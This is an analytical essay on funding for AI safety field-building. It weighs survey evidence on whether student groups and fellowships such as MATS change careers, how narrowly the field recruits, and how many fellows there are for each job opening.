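Many people can name a group as a main influence while giving it only a small share of the credit for their careers. Bergal and Zabel reported, from the team's research up to 2022, that people gave EA groups 6–7% of the career credit they gave to all EA and related sources. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or about 4–5% of the total.

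In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy also found that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44% to 53% of the influence of all 66 groups that respondents mentioned, depending on the weighting. These four were older than many of the others, so they had had more time to influence people, and their members may have been more likely to find the field anyway. Still, the average group in a scheme that funded more than 100 places could not be expected to do as well as these four.

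Neither survey followed everyone who joined a group, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, called the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". If the 82 people who named a group in 2023 came from 1,000 members, groups influenced about 8% of members, but if they came from 10,000, the share was under 1%. The survey results would be the same either way. The surveys would also miss any student who came to a dinner, disliked the spending and never returned, which is the harm Rosenfeld feared.

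For the same reasons, nobody can use the survey to work out a cost per career changed. Dividing the fellowship's $5.9 million by 82 people gives about $72,000 each. If only a quarter of the 82 would have stayed out of the field without their group, the cost rises to about $290,000. If all 82 would have stayed out, and the survey reached only a fifth of the people the groups had influenced, it falls to about $14,000. All three figures also compare money mostly spent after 2022 with careers mostly influenced before then.

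It is easier to estimate how many careers the fellowship needed to change to justify its cost. Suppose that each additional person contributes $100,000 a year more than they cost, and that only three years count because AI is advancing so quickly. The fellowship then had to bring in about 20 people who would otherwise have stayed out, or one for every five places it supported. That seems achievable, so it is hard to call the total excessive. But those 20 must have joined because of the funding, and volunteers would have run some of these groups without it. The estimate also leaves out any potential recruits the spending drove away.

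### Evidence since 2023

Rose said that newer evaluation work also suggested student groups were often very effective, but gave no numbers. *CEA is growing again*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), reports that the number of highly engaged members in the groups CEA supports rose from about 200 in 2024 to about 275 in 2025. At a few universities where CEA gives more intensive help, the number rose from 36 to 84. The report gives the growth as 135% and 233%, but the counts imply about 38% and 133%. These figures measure engagement with EA, and a student can be highly engaged without changing careers. A new CEA staff member, hired to build up its evaluation work, said that measuring CEA's effect on careers was a top priority.

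Kairos now estimates that the most promising people in its programs start having an impact after 5 to 9 months, rather than the one to three years it once assumed. This would make student groups useful even if little time remains before transformative AI. However, the estimate covers only the most promising participants, and Kairos has a stake in the result because its work depends on it.

The AI safety group at Georgia Tech reported that more than 15 of its members took up roles in the field in the 2025–26 academic year (Khire, yix and colleagues, *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*). If the group had spent $40,000, the top of the old range for expenses, and only three of them owed their roles to it, each of those three placements would have cost about $13,000. That would be very cheap, but the group calls the year an outlier.

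Coefficient Giving does publish estimates of benefit per dollar for other grantmaking. After a separate call for programs that help people into high-impact careers, it predicted about $5,500 of social benefit for every dollar it gave. A forecast that large needs checking against results. The organizer fellowship could be checked this way, because by August 2022 it had turned down 31 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated. The program could count how many members of those organizers' groups now work in the field, and compare them with the groups of organizers who only narrowly won funding. The two sets of groups would not be identical, but the comparison would include people who left and come much closer to measuring what the money achieved.

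## Does the program recruit too narrow a group, and more people than there are jobs?

Even a program that changes many careers can recruit the wrong mix of people, or too many people. These are separate problems, because a field can have more young researchers than it needs and still lack experienced managers.

### How recruits come to resemble one another

Published data on who works in AI safety are limited and mostly from 2024. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 people who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one, compared with two to one in a parallel survey of EA members. In *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, Kidd described the median fellow in a 2024 cohort of MATS, which he co-directs, as a 26-year-old man studying for a master's degree. The ratio of male to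 female applicants fell from 4.6 to 2.6 between MATS's winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 programs.

Several steps in recruitment tend to select similar people, starting with the choice of universities. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, four elite universities accounted for about half of the influence of all the student groups. Similarly, six of the nine people who give personal accounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* came through circles at Harvard, Stanford, Oxford or Cambridge.

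Fellowships select for research skill, mostly in technical research. Among 719 MATS applicants who gave their gender, men leaned most strongly toward interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and women toward AI governance. A field that recruits mainly through technical fellowships will therefore tend to recruit men, even if every selection panel is fair.

Hiring narrows the group again. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that employers gave the most weight to whether a candidate had worked with someone they trusted, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. This is a sensible way to avoid a bad hire, but it helps people who already know the field's senior staff, whom people usually meet through a fellowship.

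Geography also narrows the pool of candidates. American policy jobs usually require living in or near Washington, and European ones in or near Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that the few programs open to people elsewhere recruit technical people.

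### What experienced outsiders report

People with long careers elsewhere have particular trouble getting into AI safety. In one set of interviews, 18 professionals with an average of about 15 years' experience described the obstacles they had faced in trying to move into the field. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven eventually felt unable to keep trying. Five people on the hiring side said their questions about values really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Separately, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people in AI safety had called former government staff too rigid for the field.

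The interviewers found most of their 18 subjects through an earlier article on the same problem, so people who struggled are probably overrepresented. Employers also had reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials.

The field may also be looking for field-builders in too few places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims there are "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from EA organizers. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find. Another commenter still called the claim astounding, since environmental, labor, religious and voter-registration movements have employed organizers for decades, and the Sierra Club alone has chapters in every American state. If such people are only hard to find, a funder could pay for the search.

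In the program's public call for proposals, Rose and Bergal say they want to help people from outside computer science and machine learning. Their examples include a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and a weekly London meetup for mid-career people. But these projects are hypothetical, and the call doesn't show how much money has gone to such work. Bergal's more recent list of priorities includes programs for mid-career professionals, but these would be in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the list also includes more retreats for promising university students.

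Bergal also observes that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now more often discover the subject directly. This weakens the complaint that the field recruits from a single movement. It weakens the complaint about research skill and personal contacts less, because newcomers who have never heard of EA still apply to the same fellowships.

Some insiders worry instead that recruitment has become too broad. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 essay by Kidd, one critic said that half of recent MATS fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts partly agreed with the critic, saying that a few people in the eighth seemed never to have thought about the question, though most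 were very concerned.

These observations are compatible if MATS has become better at finding skilled researchers but has run out of people who have long cared about the subject. Recruiting more widely would probably bring in more people who know little about the field's central concern, so a funder that wants variety has to pay for teaching as well as outreach.

### How many fellows are there for each job?

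By 2023, before the recent growth, critics were already saying that the field produced more aspiring researchers than it had jobs for. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) answered that the field would grow and that MATS alumni would found organizations that could hire.

The number of fellows has since become very large for such a small field. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Places are still hard to get, and many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, a research fellowship, says programs like its own accept 1–5%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage).

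The best count of jobs is in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese listed the organizations in the field and estimated the staff of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. McAleese estimated annual growth at 21% for technical staff and about 30% for the rest.

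At those rates, the whole field would have 231 to 330 new posts a year. With 2,000 to 2,500 fellows, that is about 6 to 11 fellows per post.

The growth rates are less reliable than they look. McAleese assumed that every organization had been its present size since it was founded, which overstates the field's earlier size and understates its growth. The 30% also comes from fitting a straight line, which adds the same number of posts every year and so has no constant percentage rate. McAleese's older estimate was 400 staff in 2022. Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year. At that rate, there would be 440 new posts in a year and about five fellows for each post. However, some of the apparent growth comes from organizations that the newer count includes and the older one left out.

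McAleese's count of the field may also be too low. It includes only 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and leaves out people who work on safety part of the time. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot Impact has reached now have full-time jobs in AI safety. If that figure and McAleese's total were both right and used the same definition, BlueDot's students would make up about nine-tenths of the field. BlueDot probably counts many jobs that McAleese does not. A commenter guessed from the size of past revisions that the field could be 50% to 100% larger than the count, though McAleese attributed part of those revisions to a change of method.

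Two other problems make the ratio too high. Some people take several fellowships, and each program counts them. One researcher listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026) had already completed two other fellowships. Employers also hire to replace people who leave, which creates openings without making the field larger.

The table starts from the middle of each range and adds these corrections one at a time. The share of repeated places and the rate of departures are guesses, chosen to show how much each could matter.

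| Assumption added | Fellows | Openings | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,250 fellows; 1,100 staff growing 25% a year | 2,250 | 275 | 8.2 |
| A quarter of places go to people already counted | 1,690 | 275 | 6.1 |
| 10% of staff leave each year and employers replace them | 1,690 | 385 | 4.4 |
| The field is 50% larger than the count | 1,690 | 578 | 2.9 |
| The field is 100% larger than the count | 1,690 | 770 | 2.2 |

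Other corrections would raise the ratio. Employers also hire people who never took a fellowship, and if those people took half the openings, the ratio in the last row would go back up to 4.4. Fellows from earlier years may also still be looking for work. But some fellows return to a degree and won't need a job for years. The original estimate of 6 to 11 fellows per opening is probably too high, but it takes several generous assumptions to bring it close to one.

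### Why MATS's results may not carry over

MATS has had 446 fellows so far, and it says about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. But all programs together could not match the 80% rate at their present scale. If 80% of 2,250 fellows found work in the field this year, they would take 1,800 jobs, far more than the 1,100 that McAleese counted in total.

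MATS is also unusual in that almost every fellow can have a mentor to vouch for them, since each cohort places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. The program is moving to three cohorts a year, which would make about 360 fellows, roughly a sixth of the total (MATS, 2026). Short or remote programs give employers much less information about a fellow. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a compilation of results from several fellowships that also came out at around 80%, but its compiler gave several reasons to distrust the figure.

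The evidence on MATS has gaps. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey of the first four programs, in which 78% of respondents were working on alignment. Only 72 people answered, or 46% of the alumni, so the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to about 90%, if all of them did. The 78% also combines 49% who had jobs or internships with 29% who were doing independent research, and someone living on a short grant has not necessarily found a job. A later survey drew 123 responses, but MATS warns that it is heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni.

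In December 2024, MATS reported on fellows who had stayed for an extra research period. Within five months of finishing, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organizations. A third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, and 17% had not found employment. MATS had chosen to support these fellows for longer, so the average fellow elsewhere probably has a harder time finding work at first.

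### A surplus of juniors and a shortage of everyone else

The MATS interviews help explain why employers complain that they cannot find staff in a field with so many trainees. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Organizations that cannot supervise anyone else hire only people who can work almost alone, so they may reject a capable beginner even when they have money for the salary. Some larger employers could have supervised more people, but limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

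Jobs outside research can instead lack qualified applicants. They often draw hundreds of applications, but sometimes five or fewer applicants meet the core requirements of competence, commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety. About 20 research fellowships train thousands of people, while about seven programs for other roles will train around 300 in 2026. 80,000 Hours gives the example of IAPS, a policy institute that received thousands of applications for its fellowship but only a few qualified ones for a job helping to run it.

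How severe this shortage looks depends on what employers require. One hiring manager in the interviews with experienced outsiders routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to advance. If the shortage is of AI safety knowledge, employers could teach some of it after hiring. They might also test people sooner. Some organizations told MATS that four-week work trials would let them assess four to five times as many candidates as a three-month fellowship does. Such trials would particularly help outsiders, who have no trusted mentor to recommend them.

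### The case for recruiting more, and the harm it can do

The program responds that field-building is still undersupplied. Bergal calls it "massively underrated relative to its impact", and 80,000 Hours, a grantee, calls it badly neglected. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which surveyed attendees at a February 2026 summit, also reports broad agreement that the field lacks people rather than money. A commenter objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, which the commenter estimated made up perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

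This reply argues persuasively that the field lacks people who can run programs, but it does not show that the field needs more trainees of the present kind. One summit respondent thought that recruiting experienced people who could found and lead organizations mattered much more than recruiting juniors, and described most existing fellowships as internship programs for the AI companies. If another field-builder trained 200 beginners in research, competition for jobs would get worse, whereas training 20 research managers could create room for some of those beginners.

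Bergal concedes that field-building can do harm, such as misrepresenting key ideas to a wide audience and alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. 80,000 Hours adds that it can steer people away from more useful work, and that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage. Both think the good outweighs the harm, but both have a stake in the answer, and 80,000 Hours admits that people who never joined are hard to survey.

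Some of the harm falls on applicants. At an average acceptance rate of 5%, filling 2,250 places takes 45,000 applications. If each takes four hours, applicants spend 180,000 hours in total, or about 90 years of full-time work. They learn something from the process, but most get little explanation of why they were rejected. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programs could list similar fellowships in their rejection emails and share the names of applicants who narrowly missed a place, both of which would take little effort.

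Recruits may also end up making AI more powerful. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped with recruiting workshops from 2018 to 2020. The participant whose mind the commenter most obviously changed left an unrelated job a few months later to build more capable AI at OpenAI. In the comments on Bergal's essay, someone from MATS said that about eight alumni work in safety for every one in a capabilities role like that. At that ratio, MATS does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much damage as one safety researcher does good. In a 2023 post, Kidd estimated that each safety researcher instead offsets five to ten capabilities researchers. That estimate rests on judgment, and it would be less favorable if much of the safety work at AI companies also helped them build stronger systems.

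### Will new money or automation change the number of jobs?

The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts imply that philanthropic funding will be about $1.2 billion higher in 2026 than in 2025. If a quarter of that increase paid for staff at $250,000 each, it would support about 1,200 new jobs, close to the number of fellows left over in the table's middle rows. But if those jobs went to beginners and each supervisor could manage four of them, they would need 300 supervisors, more than a quarter of the staff McAleese counted.

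The other way to create jobs is to found new organizations. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, reports that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. If both trends continued for three years, there would be about three times as many applicants per working researcher as now. Kidd concludes that the field should help more people become founders, since founders create jobs. But employing 1,000 more fellows each year in organizations of ten people would take 100 new organizations a year, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that the field now founds a few tens, of which perhaps only a few achieve much. A commenter on Kidd's essay also argued that people should usually gain experience in the field before founding anything. If so, this year's fellows cannot create many of the jobs they need.

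Automation could shrink the number of junior jobs before the new money has much effect. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, or between late 2027 and late 2030. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted bad code that someone then had to redo. Employers thought that judgment about which research to pursue and the ability to direct AI systems would become more valuable.

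A commenter on Bergal's essay went further, guessing that about half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter suggested giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Others replied that the smartest newcomers use AI to learn faster, and that much of the field's value comes from explaining the risks and persuading people. The first commenter agreed that this work was less exposed to automation.

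The timing is worst for student groups, because a first-year undergraduate who joins one in 2026 will graduate around 2030, near the end of the period in which employers expect to need fewer juniors. A mid-career manager could start work within months. But if AI systems take over the tasks beginners learn from, the field will also lose its usual way of producing senior researchers, so a funder that stopped training juniors altogether could worsen the shortage of mentors.
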